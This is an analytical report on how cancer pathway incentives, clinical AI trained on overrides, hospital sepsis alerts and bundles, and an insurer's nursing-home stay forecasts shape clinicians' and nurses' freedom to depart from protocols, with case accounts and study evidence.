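UnitedHealthcare ended its Cancer Therapy Pathways reward on 1 January 2026 (*Cancer Therapy Pathways reward incentive ending*, 2025). Pathway use still counts towards payment for some practices, as one of seven measures in a pilot described in its *Oncology Pay for Performance (P4P) program*. The other measures include avoidable hospital admissions and end-of-life care, so a single departure from a pathway should matter less.

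Anthem, another large insurer, paid $350 when a patient started an on-pathway regimen and $350 a month after that, according to AIS Health's *Oncology P4P program boosted evidence-based care*. It ended those payments in December 2022 and moved the pathways into a wider scheme. Practices in that scheme can share in savings and still have an incentive to follow the pathways, according to *Improving Cancer Care With Data-Driven Collaboration* from Anthem's parent company, Elevance Health.

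Some programmes still pay practices directly for each patient treated on a pathway. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan's *Oncology Value Management program through Carelon* (2026) sets out the current terms for members of a car workers' retirement trust. Carelon, owned by Elevance, writes the pathways and reviews the requests. Practices in the participating states can bill an extra fee when on-pathway treatment starts and again monthly for up to five months. Carelon may still authorise a regimen outside the pathway, but the practice gets no extra fee. Before refusing a request, Carelon must discuss the case with the prescriber if the prescriber wishes.

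The Michigan programme controls oncologists in two ways. The insurer denies claims for unauthorised treatment, and an oncologist who leaves the pathway with authorisation loses only a bonus. Losing a bonus is milder than the discipline an insurer's employees can face for missing a target, but the incentive applies to every patient for whom a pathway exists. Edge, whose centre, Roswell Park, uses pathway results in its contracts with insurers, warns that rewarding strict adherence "could lead to worse care". Roswell Park reviews departures partly to show those insurers why its oncologists left the pathway, because Edge is uncomfortable sending out unreviewed adherence percentages.

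### Effects on prescribing, cost and patients

Payment changed prescribing only slightly. The ASCO Post's *Effect of a Pay-for-Performance Program on Prescriptions and Spending for Oncology Drugs* summarises a study of Anthem's scheme by Justin Bekelman and colleagues. They compared prescribing before and after the insurer introduced the scheme in 14 states, for 25,042 patients with breast, colon or lung cancer. The share of patients who received a regimen endorsed by the scheme rose from 57.1% to 62.2%, so more than a third still received something else.

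In the study, spending on cancer drugs rose by $3,339 per patient over six months, and patients paid $253 more out of pocket. Total spending rose by an estimated $2,772 (confidence interval −$181 to $5,725). AIS Health, in an article that Anthem reproduced on its website, describes this as no change in total spending. The interval includes zero but lies mostly above it. Anthem funded the data company's work on the study.

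A later study appears to show the opposite. *Association between oncology clinical pathway utilization and toxicity and cost outcomes* used a national insurer's records for 8,357 patients with advanced cancer between 2018 and 2021. Total costs per patient were $17,589 lower on pathway regimens, hospital admissions were similar, and emergency visits were slightly more common, according to Oncology Nursing News' *On-Pathway Regimens Associated With Significant Cost Savings in Cancer Care* (2023). The researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, but insurance records contain little information about why an oncologist left the pathway, and a patient who cannot take the usual drug may be expensive to treat anyway. Pathway developers also use price to choose between otherwise equal regimens, so some of the saving comes from how they define the pathway.

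The two results are compatible. Bekelman's team measured what happened when an insurer paid doctors to change their prescribing, and the doctors may have moved from older, cheaper drugs to newer ones with better evidence. The later study compared patients whose doctors had already chosen differently. Neither study showed that patients lived longer. Dana-Farber reported in 2017 that costs for advanced lung cancer fell after it introduced pathways, while survival stayed about the same. However, a comparison with earlier patients can't separate the effect of the pathways from that of other changes.

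There is much less evidence on how oncologists feel about their autonomy, and most of it comes from people who run the programmes. Kolevska says Kaiser's oncologists at first asked why they needed pathways when they already had national guidelines. She presents the pathways as a way to protect physicians' freedom to practise and keep prior authorisation out, so physicians accept a standard set by colleagues partly to avoid one enforced by an insurer. She also says she signs chemotherapy orders with more confidence because her peers have checked them. An anonymous survey of the oncologists whose pathway use fell below 50% would be more informative than the director's view.

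### Departures that correct the protocol

Dana-Farber analyses departures from its pathways by branch, recording why physicians leave and what they prescribe instead. Jackman and colleagues say that these data can reveal poor care or a branch that needs another look. If ten oncologists leave at one branch for the same drug, the branch is probably out of date. An oncologist who leaves at many branches may have a habit worth discussing. An overall percentage for each doctor would not distinguish these cases.

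Intermountain Healthcare, a hospital system based in Utah, went further and expected clinicians to depart from a protocol when a patient needed something else. Brent James, who led its quality programme for many years, called its protocols "shared baselines". A team of clinicians drafts each protocol knowing that it won't fit every patient, and the hospital builds it into daily work so that following it takes little effort. The team tracks clinicians' departures and the patients' results, and uses both to correct the protocol. In James's account, the approach grew out of a protocol for setting ventilators in patients with severe lung failure. Doctors often departed from the early versions, but did so less as the team revised them.

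An insurer's target can produce the same rise in adherence for a different reason. At Intermountain, doctors followed the protocol more often because the team had changed it to suit their patients. Under a target, they may follow it more often because they lose money when they depart from it, even though the protocol has not changed. The committee then loses the departures it would have used to learn what to fix.

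### Training clinical AI on overrides

Singh, Gupta and colleagues, who work for a company called Altitude, propose automating this kind of correction in *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), which covers chronic illness such as heart failure, not cancer. They suggest treating each override as training data, as developers do when they train chatbots on people's choices between two answers. If the AI recommends one treatment and the clinician picks another, the pair becomes a training example of which treatment is better for that patient.

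The lesson is only sound if the clinician rejected the recommendation because it was wrong. Singh and colleagues distinguish five kinds of override:

| Why the clinician overrode | Example | What developers should change |
|---|---|---|
| Had information missing from the record | Patient admits to not taking a medicine | The patient data that the AI uses |
| Disagreed on the same information | Experienced doctor rejects a drug because potassium is high | The recommendation |
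| Agreed, but lacked time, staff or tools | No time to explain the drug at this visit | Nothing |
| Had to follow a local rule | Clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The AI's information about local rules |
| Lacked the skill or confidence to act | Nurse practitioner has never started the drug | The support given to the clinician |

Treating these kinds of reasons alike can cause a model to drop good advice. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians refuse to start a recommended heart failure drug because they have never prescribed it, and refer patients to a cardiologist instead. A model that counts every override equally will rate the drug as a poor choice and stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias.

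To address this, they give skilled clinicians more weight. They model the probability that a clinician prefers treatment a′ to the recommendation r as σ(β × [R(a′) − R(r)]), where R is the estimated value of each treatment and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The weight β equals β₀ + β₁κ, where κ is the clinician's skill in that area, from 0 to 1. An override by a highly skilled clinician therefore changes the model more than a beginner's override does. But if β₁ is small compared with β₀, the 35 inexperienced clinicians will still outweigh the other 15.

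The skill score creates a problem for autonomy because the software estimates κ partly from how well the model predicts a clinician's decisions. An expert who is right when the model is wrong can therefore look unskilled, and the expert's objections then count for less. Singh and colleagues recognise the circularity and would check the finished model against patients' outcomes. They also let R depend on how the insurer pays, so the "best" treatment for the same patient could differ between contracts. An oncologist worried about payment for adherence would then face recommendations that also depend on payment.

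Proponents of one- or two-click answers say this format is needed to collect enough data, and they think free text wastes useful information. But typed comments have exposed broken alert rules, which suggests that free text is useful at least for finding errors.

Singh and colleagues' most important warning is about advice the system no longer shows. Once the model ranks a recommendation too low to display, clinicians can't accept or override it, so no new data can show that dropping it was a mistake. They give the example of an organisation that has trained its clinicians to refer few patients to cardiologists. The clinicians override referral advice until the AI stops offering it. The few patients who badly need a cardiologist then get worse, and no one connects this to the missing advice, while the override rate is low and every dashboard looks normal.

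A cancer committee is partly protected from this because it reviews the published trials several times a year, regardless of what its own doctors have been prescribing. According to Lokay, ClinicalPath also puts new drugs in a library where oncologists can choose them before the committee has endorsed them. For AI, Singh and colleagues recommend periodically testing low-ranked recommendations on cases held back from training, comparing the system's advice with guidelines, and tracking what it has stopped recommending. They have not yet published results showing that any of these measures work in a clinic.

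## Sepsis alerts and bundles that staff are expected to follow

Hospitals expect staff to act on sepsis within hours, whereas an oncologist choosing chemotherapy usually has days to decide and can often depart from the pathway by typing a short reason. A nurse often receives the sepsis alert first and may not have the authority to reject it.

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It kills about 10 million people a year, 350,000 of them in the United States, according to UC San Diego Health's *Artificial intelligence has the potential to transform medical care*. Prompt antibiotics can save lives, but the early signs, such as a fast pulse or confusion, are common in other illnesses. Hospitals therefore require staff to complete a set of tests and treatments, called a bundle, by fixed deadlines, and use software to alert them when to start.

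### How an alert becomes treatment

Simpler sepsis alerts count warning signs. In Northern Light Health's *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025), an alert appears when a patient has at least two general signs of inflammation and at least one sign of a failing organ. Predictive alerts use much more data. According to Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024), the model at UC San Diego tracks over 150 variables for each emergency patient, including vital signs, laboratory results and medical history. It sends no alert if another condition explains the pattern better.

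Hospitals also differ in who has to respond. The nurse at Northern Light must notify a physician or other prescriber, ask for direction and document the call. At UC San Diego, the alert goes to emergency nurses, who can pass it on to physicians. At Goshen Health, a unit secretary takes the alert to the prescriber first, and the nurse gets the tracking sheet only if the prescriber still suspects sepsis, according to Infection Control Today (2026).

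Some hospitals let nurses begin parts of the bundle under a standing protocol, before a doctor has seen the patient. This saves time when the alert is right, but it also means that a software alert can lead to treatment that no physician has chosen for that patient.

### What SEP-1 requires

Many American hospitals build their bundles around SEP-1, a quality measure run by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. It covers adult inpatients with severe sepsis or septic shock, the form in which blood pressure falls dangerously or the circulation otherwise fails. National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 0500* sets out an earlier version, and Houston Methodist's *ED Sepsis Management* (2026) shows how one hospital presents the steps today. In simplified form they are:

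| Deadline | Patients | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | All with severe sepsis | Measure lactate, take blood cultures, give antibiotics |
| 3 hours | Low blood pressure or septic shock | Give 30 mL of fluid per kg of body weight |
| 6 hours | First lactate raised | Measure lactate again |
| 6 hours | Blood pressure still low after the fluid | Give a vasopressor |
| 6 hours | Blood pressure still low, or first lactate 4 or more | Reassess fluid needs and circulation |

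Lactate is an acid that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, and sometimes for other reasons. A vasopressor raises blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels.

SEP-1 is a composite measure, so a case fails if staff miss one applicable step. OU Health's *Sepsis Process Improvement* (2025) reports compliance of 57% to 60% nationally and 38% at OU Health's Oklahoma City hospital in the 2024 fiscal year. These percentages alone don't show whether a case failed because of late antibiotics, a repeat test that nobody ordered, or a sensible departure from the bundle that nobody documented properly.

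### Giving less fluid

The fluid step requires 2.1 litres for a patient weighing 70 kg. A patient with heart or kidney failure may not tolerate that much, and the excess can collect in the lungs. Doctors once had few ways to give less without failing the measure. In ICD10monitor's *SEP-1 Adapts to Volume Concerns*, a physician describes one, which was to explain the risk, tell the patient they could decline the fluid, and document the refusal. SEP-1 accepted the refusal as grounds for exclusion, so the doctor's judgement that the patient needed less fluid had to be recorded as the patient's decision.

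Since January 2022, SEP-1 has allowed less than 30 mL/kg of fluid if a physician, advanced practice nurse or physician assistant documents the amount and the reason. Medicare's contractor, the Quality Reporting Center, explained that year that 30 mL/kg is "still the default", but that the documented smaller amount becomes that patient's target. Valid reasons include a good response to less fluid and concern about fluid overload. The Quality Reporting Center (2024) confirmed that staff still have to start the fluid on time and give the full target volume.

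Medicare revises the manual often. Its contractor briefed hospitals on version 5.18a in May 2026, and version 5.19 changes the sepsis guidance again for discharges starting in January 2027. A hospital therefore needs to check the current wording before it designs a form.

Houston Methodist's *Sepsis Order Sets Updated* tells clinicians to enter the amount of fluid in the order and, for patients who are not obese, to answer whether it equals 30 mL/kg. If they answer no, they select a reason. This is required justification, but SEP-1, Medicare's sepsis quality measure, doesn't count the justified departure as a failure, unlike UnitedHealthcare's old reward for following cancer pathways.

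The exception matters because the evidence for the standard volume is modest. According to SCCM's *2026 SSC Adult Guidelines Updates*, the latest international guideline still conditionally recommends at least 30 mL/kg and adds remarks on tailoring the dose. Guideline panels make a recommendation conditional when they expect most patients to benefit but think some should be treated differently. A hospital that makes the volume compulsory is therefore stricter than both the guideline and Medicare.

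### How the measure affects payment

For years, Medicare cut payments to hospitals that failed to report their SEP-1 results, but not to those that scored poorly. Starting with payments for the 2026 fiscal year, SEP-1 is part of Medicare's value-based purchasing programme, which withholds 2% of participating hospitals' basic inpatient payments and redistributes the money according to their scores. Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *SEP-1 Is Changing* (2026) warns that the scores are beginning to have a material effect on hospitals' income. However, SEP-1 is only one of several measures in the programme, so it determines a small part of that 2%.

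According to the American Hospital Association, Medicare will also count readmissions after sepsis in a separate penalty programme, but has delayed their effect on payment by a year. That measure could reward hospitals for something more closely tied to patients' health than completing a checklist.

Under SEP-1, the hospital loses money when a step is missed, not the nurse or doctor who missed it. The hospital then decides how hard to press its staff. It could introduce a better order form or tell nurses to follow every alert.

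### Melissa Beebe's leukaemia patient

Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center, told The Wall Street Journal in 2023 about an alert that flagged one of her patients for sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises her account. She was sure the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. As she understood the rules, she had to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an override, and she could face discipline if she turned out to be wrong. She drew blood, though this exposed the patient to a risk of infection and could add to his costs. The test was negative for sepsis.

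UC Davis, by contrast, said that it recommends protocols such as drawing blood after an alert but does not require them. Nurses face no discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care". A nurse who strongly disagrees should use clinical judgement and contact the physician.

Beebe's and the hospital's accounts conflict over discipline, but in both, a nurse who disagrees has to involve a doctor. Beebe faced a hard stop if she was right about the rules. If the hospital was right, she had more freedom than she thought, but the misunderstanding would still have affected her patient.

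The negative test doesn't settle whether Beebe should have drawn the blood. Sepsis can be present when a blood culture finds no bacteria, and people with leukaemia are unusually prone to serious infection. A hospital could reasonably accept many unnecessary blood tests to avoid missing one case. Beebe's stronger complaint was that she couldn't find out why the software had flagged the patient, so she couldn't check whether the leukaemia, rather than an infection, had triggered the alert. OU Health's improvement plan includes adding the reason for an alert and simple instructions to the screen.

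Beebe is also a union representative, and her union campaigns for nurses' right to override AI without fear of discipline. In National Nurses United's *National Nurse magazine April-May-June 2024* (2024), she says that the alerts also miss patients: "I've sent people to ICU and that thing never went off." Her experience is evidence about the tool, but one nurse's recollections aren't enough to establish its error rate.

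### Adam Hart's dialysis patient

Adam Hart, an emergency nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, told Scientific American about an instruction with more potential for harm (*AI enters the exam room*). An elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure, and a sepsis flag appeared. The charge nurse told Hart to take her to a room, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

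Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her kidneys might not cope with the fluid, which could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, but he refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding volume. A hospital spokesperson would not discuss the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its staff.

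Nobody can know whether the change averted a life-threatening complication, as Hart believes, and some dialysis patients with sepsis do need fluid. But he had a good reason to want a doctor's decision first, and the doctor who intervened chose a treatment that avoided the risk he had raised. His account is worrying because the doctor became involved by chance. The protocol evidently gave the charge nurse a reason to insist but gave Hart no quick way to take his objection to someone who could change the order.

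The steps Beebe and Hart objected to carry different risks, so they need different rules. A blood test usually does little harm if the alert is wrong, so a protocol can direct nurses to take it while they wait for a doctor. Two litres of fluid can seriously harm some patients, so a nurse's specific objection should pause that order and bring a physician to the bedside at once, because a long delay would also be dangerous if the patient is in shock.

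### The same alert for a nurse and a doctor

The doctor in Hart's story could replace the fluid with another treatment by writing an order. Hart could only refuse, and his refusal looked like disobedience. SEP-1 also gives doctors and nurses different authority. A bedside nurse may be the first to see the dialysis catheter, but her note alone does not change the fluid target. A standing protocol widens this gap because it lets nurses start treatment without waiting for a doctor but doesn't necessarily let them withhold it.

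Becker's Hospital Review reports on a National Nurses United survey of 1,042 registered nurses, in which 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were against patients' interests. Of that group, 17% could override the algorithm, 31% could not, and 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The union opposes much of the current use of AI in nursing, and nurses with complaints may have been more likely to respond, so the 24% may not apply to nurses in general. Still, the answers suggest that many nurses experience these tools as hard stops.

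Nurses can also spend a lot of time on alerts they have no power to dismiss. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, estimated that about half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate each one. He told a union magazine that a false alert can take him nearly an hour, because he has to call the attending physician and both of them have to write a report. Kaiser told Scientific American that it tests and monitors the systems rigorously and leaves decisions to care teams. Being right half the time would be good for a sepsis alert, but whether that justifies the work depends on what staff find when an alert is true and which patients wait in the meantime.

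Nurses also affect what physicians do. Ayvaci, Mobini and Özer (2025), in *It Takes Two to Make It Right*, worked with University Hospitals in Cleveland to study how nurses' responses to sepsis alerts influence physicians' compliance with the recommended process. Both the timing and the content of a nurse's call could matter. A late call leaves the physician with less of the three hours. If the nurse says only that the computer has flagged a patient, the physician may give it little weight, but a report that the patient is also newly confused is harder to ignore. A hospital that scores only its physicians could blame them for a delay that began before they were called, or credit them for a nurse's persuasion.

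Columbia University's completed trial, *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients*, could help separate these effects because it compared alerting nurses, prescribers, both or neither. No results seem to be public yet.

There is a clinical reason to give nurses more say. *Detecting sepsis* compared nurses' and prescribers' separate reports of whether they suspected infection, and found that nurses suspected it earlier than prescribers did in patients who later moved to intensive care. The researchers think this may be because nurses spend more time at the bedside. About a third of all screens met the usual criteria for inflammation, but in almost two thirds of those, neither the nurse nor the prescriber thought infection was the cause.

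Our Lady of the Lake Health in Louisiana uses nurses' judgement before its sepsis protocol starts. Nurses answer software prompts about whether the patient has a suspected infection or an altered mental state. AONL's *Nurse-led sepsis protocol saves time, lives* reports a 39% fall in sepsis deaths and less unnecessary testing. These results come from the hospital's account of its own programme, and other changes may have contributed to them. Still, the design shows that a hospital can act quickly while taking nurses' observations into account.

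### Do the alerts save lives?

The CONCERN model uses how nurses document care to estimate a patient's risk of deterioration, from sepsis or anything else. Extra checks or a note that a patient "seems off" can raise the score. A recent randomised trial tested the model in 74 clinical units. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason says that a third of "those patients" would otherwise have died. That must mean roughly a third fewer deaths, since far fewer than a third of hospital patients die. Nurses at one hospital that uses CONCERN are expected to work out why a patient is at risk, not to start a fixed treatment. The trial didn't compare this approach with a compulsory protocol, so it can't show that this freedom caused the benefit.

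The largest trial of a sepsis alert took place in Saudi Arabia between 2019 and 2021. According to NEJM Clinician, 45 hospital wards with about 60,000 adult patients switched on electronic screening at randomly assigned times. The alert appeared when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered consciousness. It went to the nurse and the physician, and the hospitals expected them to acknowledge it and document a response. Before a ward switched, the software generated alerts but hid them from staff.

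Yaseen Arabi and colleagues, who ran the trial, reported in JAMA that screening reduced in-hospital deaths within 90 days by about 15% after statistical adjustment (confidence interval 7% to 23%). This is the best evidence that a sepsis alert can improve survival. According to Critical Care Reviews, even a small absolute reduction matters across a hospital system, but hospitals must weigh it against complications from antibiotics and the work false alarms create. The alert required a response but left the treatment to clinicians, so the result doesn't support making nurses give fluid against their judgement.

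Other alerts have had less effect. *Do Customized Electronic Health Records-Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians Treat Suspected Sepsis* examined 7,084 emergency patients at a hospital that had adapted an alert in its Epic record system. The alert came before the first antibiotic order for 78% of them but did not shorten the time to that order. Clinicians may already have suspected sepsis, or may have needed more than a warning to act sooner.

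Reminders about unfinished steps can increase compliance. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* (2024) enrolled patients only after a clinician had confirmed that sepsis seemed likely. The software paged the physician if a step of the three-hour bundle was still undone an hour before its deadline. More patients received the full bundle, but the trial of 1,377 patients was too small to show whether fewer died. Physician's Weekly's *Can Real-Time Alerts Improve Guideline Adherence in Sepsis Care?* calls the assignment random, but the hospital alternated weekly between reminders and usual care.

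Asking a clinician to confirm the diagnosis first can also make an AI alert more credible. Smith's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* describes TREWS, a system developed by Johns Hopkins and the company Bayesian Health. Clinicians at five hospitals in Maryland and Washington evaluated nearly 90% of its alerts, far more than for most drug alerts. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the cases they evaluated, so even with this well-regarded system, a rule that staff must treat every flagged patient would have started the bundle for many people without sepsis.

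Patients with sepsis got their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner when clinicians confirmed the TREWS alert within three hours than when they dismissed it, confirmed it later or never addressed it. The analysis adjusted for severity, but clinicians probably confirm obvious cases faster and would have treated those patients sooner anyway. The Saudi trial avoids this problem because it randomized when each ward began screening.

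The results also don't transfer from one model to another. Many hospitals adopted Epic's own sepsis prediction model before outside evaluations found it much less accurate than advertised. National Nurses United cites one evaluation in which the model missed over 67% of sepsis cases. Epic told Scientific American that studies of the model in clinical use had found better outcomes and that the company has since released a second version.

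### Do the bundles save lives?

Patients who receive the whole bundle die less often. In *Effects of Compliance With the Early Management Bundle (SEP-1) on Mortality Changes* (2022), Townsend and colleagues matched Medicare patients whose care met SEP-1 with similar patients whose care did not. About 22% of the first group died within 30 days, compared with 27% of the second. The Michigan Hospital Medicine Safety Consortium lists a review of observational studies in which hospital improvement programmes were associated with higher bundle compliance and lower mortality.

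These comparisons probably exaggerate the benefit. Doctors recognise typical sepsis early and complete the bundle easily. A patient with vague symptoms, heart failure and failing kidneys is harder to diagnose, more likely to get a modified treatment and more likely to die whatever the doctor does. Matching can account only for differences recorded in the data.

In *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management Bundle Performance Measure and Outcomes*, Rhee and colleagues (2021) studied whether deaths fell at 114 hospitals after Medicare introduced SEP-1 in 2015. They found that staff tested lactate more often, but that mortality did not improve beyond the existing trend. Good sepsis care can still save lives if this finding is right, because hospitals may already have been giving the most useful treatments, or may have focused on the steps that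 were easiest to document.

Neither study tests the steps separately, so a survival benefit for the bundle would not show that each part helps every patient. Fast antibiotics for a patient in septic shock have a much stronger rationale than a repeat lactate test or a fixed volume of fluid for someone on dialysis. Under SEP-1, a patient's care still fails if any one of these steps is missed, and the fluid volume is the only one for which a clinician can set a different target by giving a reason.

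## An insurer's forecast of nursing-home stays and its 1% target

SEP-1 penalises hospitals, not individual staff. At naviHealth, which manages nursing-home care for health insurers, former employees say they could lose their jobs for letting patients stay longer than a computer had forecast. They were nurses and therapists working for the payer, so the 1% target affected patients they were not treating.

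Most public information about this target comes from four 2023 stories by Casey Ross and Bob Herman in the medical news outlet STAT, collected on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. The stories draw on internal documents and interviews with current and former employees, most of them anonymous. UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020 and disputes much of the reporting. It has since renamed the business Home & Community Care, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

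### How nH Predict makes a forecast

Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay if the patient needs daily skilled nursing or therapy. Many older Americans instead have a Medicare Advantage plan, which a private insurer runs with Medicare's money. These plans must cover the same services, but the insurers review stays more closely and keep some of what they save.

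naviHealth's software, nH Predict, forecasts how long a patient will stay. A case manager enters the diagnosis and other illnesses, then answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to reach the toilet. The software finds similar patients in a database of about six million and produces a report with an estimated length of stay, the likely hours of therapy and the help the patient may need afterwards. STAT described a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease, diabetes and trouble swallowing. The forecast for him was 17 days.

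Such a forecast can help a family arrange home care or a wheelchair ramp in time. It is less suitable as a limit, because it estimates how long similar patients stayed, not how long they needed to. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that some people leave because they can't pay or their insurance is poor. Those early departures become part of the data behind the forecasts. And if the forecast is an average, many patients will need longer even when it is accurate. When STAT asked, naviHealth could not point to any peer-reviewed study of the forecasts' accuracy.

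### From forecast to appeal

Dolores Millam broke her leg in the summer of 2020 and, after surgery, entered a Wisconsin nursing home on 3 August. Her doctor had told her to keep weight off the leg for at least six weeks. The nH Predict algorithm forecast a stay of 15 days.

During a stay, the case manager gathers the patient's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a naviHealth physician, called a medical director. Case managers can approve care but cannot deny it, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The company employs about 122 medical directors and about 1,500 case managers who review continuing stays.

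A couple of days after the forecast date, at 4 p.m. on a Friday, Millam learned that UnitedHealthcare had stopped paying. She still could not stand on the leg, and staff were moving her with a mechanical lift. UnitedHealthcare would not discuss her case with STAT, so it is unclear what its reviewers considered.

Millam's daughter lost appeals to the insurer and then to an outside contractor, which found no medical need for daily skilled nursing. Millam stayed anyway and went home in late October, owing almost $40,000. A judge then ruled that the insurer had given no good reason for the denial and should pay in full. The ruling did not address how UnitedHealthcare had used the forecast.

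Winning an appeal sooner may extend a patient's stay by only a few days. Gary Bent's doctors expected him to need eight weeks of rehabilitation after brain surgery, but naviHealth began issuing denials after about six. His wife won two appeals but lost the third, which followed within days of the second. He went home with a fever and was back in hospital the next day with bacterial meningitis. It is unclear from this account whether a longer stay would have prevented the infection, but staff might have noticed it sooner.

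A former case manager told STAT that a supervisor had instructed her to request new records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so the review could start again. naviHealth explained that an obstacle to going home may have gone away, or that the company may disagree with the contractor.

### What a 1% margin allows

According to internal documents that STAT obtained, naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep stays within 3% of the forecast length. In 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%.

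A 17-day stay lasts 408 hours, so a 1% margin is about 4 hours and 5 minutes, and a 3% margin is just over 12 hours. Because insurers generally count these stays in whole days, a case manager could meet a 1% limit for this patient only by having him discharged by the forecast day.

But the documents apply the 1% target to patients' combined days. If the software allotted ten patients a total of 100 days, they could stay 101. One case manager had 27 patients when STAT visited. If the forecast for each had been 17 days, the total would have been 459 days and the margin about 4.6 days. One patient who needed five extra days would exceed it.

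A target for total days is more flexible than a limit on each patient's stay, because a case manager can give someone an extra week if others leave early. But each extension makes the next one harder to grant, and a case manager with several very sick patients may miss the target without misjudging any of them.

The 2022 and 2023 targets may not be directly comparable. The 2023 document included "short stays", in which a patient chooses to recover at home or soon returns to hospital, while the 2022 document did not mention them. If short stays count like any others, they make the newer target easier to meet than the drop from 3% to 1% suggests. Perversely, a patient with a 17-day forecast who deteriorates and returns to hospital on day 3 would then give the case manager 14 days to use for other patients.

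### Discipline, and UnitedHealth's reply

Former employees told STAT that they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals that included length of stay. Missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, also contributed to her firing.

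A naviHealth spokesperson said that the 1% figure was based on company-wide data and was one of several measures, and that supervisors did not apply it to any one patient's care or judge an employee on it alone. The documents partly support this, since the target was an overall figure and appeared among other measures. But one document listed it among an individual case manager's goals, and a staff presentation tracked monthly results against it.

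More broadly, UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict is a guide for planning care and does not make coverage decisions. In its 2026 memorandum, the company states that only medical directors deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the forecast. It adds that case managers use the forecast to help set review dates but remain responsible for the schedule.

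Even if all of that is true, the forecast can affect who loses coverage. A patient whose case is reviewed on day 15 can be denied coverage that day, while a patient whose review is on day 30 cannot. A case manager under pressure to meet a target may also refer borderline patients to a medical director instead of approving more days. The physician still makes the decision, but the forecast and the target influence which cases the physician sees.

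Some evidence suggests that forecasts also reached the physicians. In 2019 a naviHealth medical director cited a forecast of 16.6 days in asserting that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, no longer met Medicare's criteria. Her insurer stopped paying on day 17, and a judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". But UnitedHealth did not insure Walter and did not yet own naviHealth, so her case does not show what naviHealth's medical directors do now.

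STAT also saw messages from 2021 in which employees complained that physicians were denying longer stays to patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor wrote that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". naviHealth said it was unaware of these complaints and that it trains its physicians to read the whole file. Requiring a physician to make the decision gives the patient little protection if that physician doesn't read the file.

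### What is left to the treating physician

nH Predict does not stop a treating physician from recommending a longer stay. The insurer controls only whether it pays. For a family that can't find $40,000, this works like a hard stop, with approval in the hands of a company that saves money by refusing.

The doctor or nursing home therefore has to justify the patient's care to the payer. STAT obtained a training document on how case managers should respond if a nurse argued that a patient was not safe to leave. They were to reply that the forecast was already based on a comparison with similar people around the country, and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay.

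It is reasonable to ask a doctor how a patient differs from the comparison group if the doctor can see the comparison. Staff at a Massachusetts hospital said that when they asked insurers to explain denials, they were told the information was proprietary. naviHealth said it routinely shares the forecast's findings, if not the report itself. Even with those findings, a doctor who doesn't know which patients are in the comparison group can only guess how their own patient differs.

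Approval can also depend on which doctor contests the denial. Karl Sandin, a rehabilitation doctor in California, said that naviHealth's physicians often knew little about his patients, but that he frequently persuaded them to approve rehabilitation in hospital because he had many years of experience contesting denials. A doctor with less experience or more patients might give up, and may still be held responsible for the result if the patient goes home too soon.

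Some restrictions applied before a stay began. Until November 2023, naviHealth's frontline reviewers could not approve skilled care for most permanent nursing-home residents and had to send those requests to a physician. They faced similar limits for some patients with dementia or wounds. Employees said the physicians usually denied these requests. naviHealth disputed this and said complicated cases needed a physician's expertise, but it also said it did not know its own denial rates. It lifted the restrictions after a review found that frontline staff could handle more of the cases.

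### What the Lokken lawsuit has settled

Gene Lokken's estate and other patients or their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They want to represent everyone whose Medicare Advantage benefits the company denied because of nH Predict. Their main claims have different kinds of support, and the court has not yet ruled on whether any are true.

| Claim | Source | Position in court |
|---|---|---|
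| naviHealth set a 1% target | Internal documents reported by STAT | No finding |
| nH Predict makes coverage decisions | Plaintiffs' allegation, which UnitedHealth denies | Left for later |
| nH Predict has a 90% error rate | Plaintiffs' allegation | No finding |
| Denials more than doubled after naviHealth's arrival | Senate staff report | Cited in an order about documents |

In Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs base the widely circulated 90% figure on their belief that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. That rate does not measure how often the forecasts are wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the rate could be much lower if every denial were appealed. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but they cite a study of a different market, the insurance plans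 sold under the Affordable Care Act.

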